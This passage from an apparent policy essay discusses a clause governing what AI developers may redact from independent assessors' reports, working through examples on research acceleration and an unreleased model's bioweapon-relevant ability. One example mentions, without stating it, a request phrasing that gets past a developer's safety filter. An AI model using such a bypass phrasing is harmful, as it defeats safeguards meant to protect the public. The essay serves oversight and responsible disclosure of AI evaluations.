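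Suppose an assessor finds that AI has doubled a developer's pace of research. The assessor wants to publish the overall estimate, a chart showing how much each kind of research task has sped up, and a description of a new training method that accounts for much of the gain. Under the clause, the developer can remove the description of the method, because the method is secret and a competitor could copy it. It can't remove the estimate, because that is a conclusion about how serious the risk is. This holds even if the estimate would encourage competitors to invest more in automating research. If that were reason enough to remove it, a developer could suppress any finding that its technology works.

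Other researchers need the chart to judge whether the acceleration will continue, because a speed-up in only one kind of task may soon be limited by delays in others. But a competitor could use it to decide where to put its engineers. The referee could allow a rougher version stating, for example, that more than half of the gain came from running experiments and that tasks requiring human judgment had barely sped up. If even this would reveal too much, the chart must be removed, and the assessor must tell readers that it was important.

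The referee can reasonably favour removal in close cases about technical detail, because nobody can take back a published secret. The clause could also let the assessor ask again after a year, since a training method that competitors have discovered for themselves no longer needs protection.

Even with a strict referee, the public might lose much of the evidence behind a report like METR's. A second assessor could partly make up for this by examining the full evidence and publishing whether it reached the same conclusion. This wouldn't fully satisfy Cotra, because two assessors who agree could both be wrong, particularly if they trained at the same institutions and use the same methods, but it would be better than a single verdict that nobody else can check.

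### A hazardous result

Now suppose an assessor tests an unreleased model and finds that it can help people without laboratory training to rescue a failed experiment, an ability that could be useful to someone making a biological weapon. The draft report contains four things:

- the conclusion that the model has this ability, with the success rate
- the name of the laboratory technique and the advice the model gave
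- a way of phrasing requests that gets past the developer's filter
- the fact that the developer's staff had known about the filter's weakness for two months

The developer asks the assessor to remove all four as hazardous. The technique and the advice have to come out under ground (d), probably for good, because nobody can fix the underlying biology. The phrasing comes out under (c), but the assessor may publish it after 30 days unless the referee extends that period because the filter still doesn't work or the same phrasing defeats other companies' filters. The success rate stays in, since it wouldn't help anyone carry out the experiment. The two months' delay also stays in because, though embarrassing, it would tell a criminal nothing useful once the report leaves out the phrasing.

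The developer might request too few removals. Its staff could miss a dangerous detail, or allow one to be published because it makes the model look impressive. Assessors can also misjudge hazards, especially if they are proud of a striking result. The clause therefore lets a public authority request removals on grounds (c) and (d), subject to the same duty to give reasons and the same referee as the developer.

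More rarely, the conclusion itself is dangerous. For example, the model's output might show that a route to a weapon works when experts had believed it impossible. Announcing even that much would tell an attacker which route to try. The referee could then withhold the conclusion under item 4, while the authority received the full report. The published version would still mark the gap and name the ground for it, so readers would guess that the assessor had found something serious. They might guess wrong about what it was, and the developer couldn't correct them without revealing the secret. This is unfair to a developer that has done nothing wrong, but if the removal were hidden, any developer could claim a hazard and suppress an unwelcome conclusion without anyone noticing.
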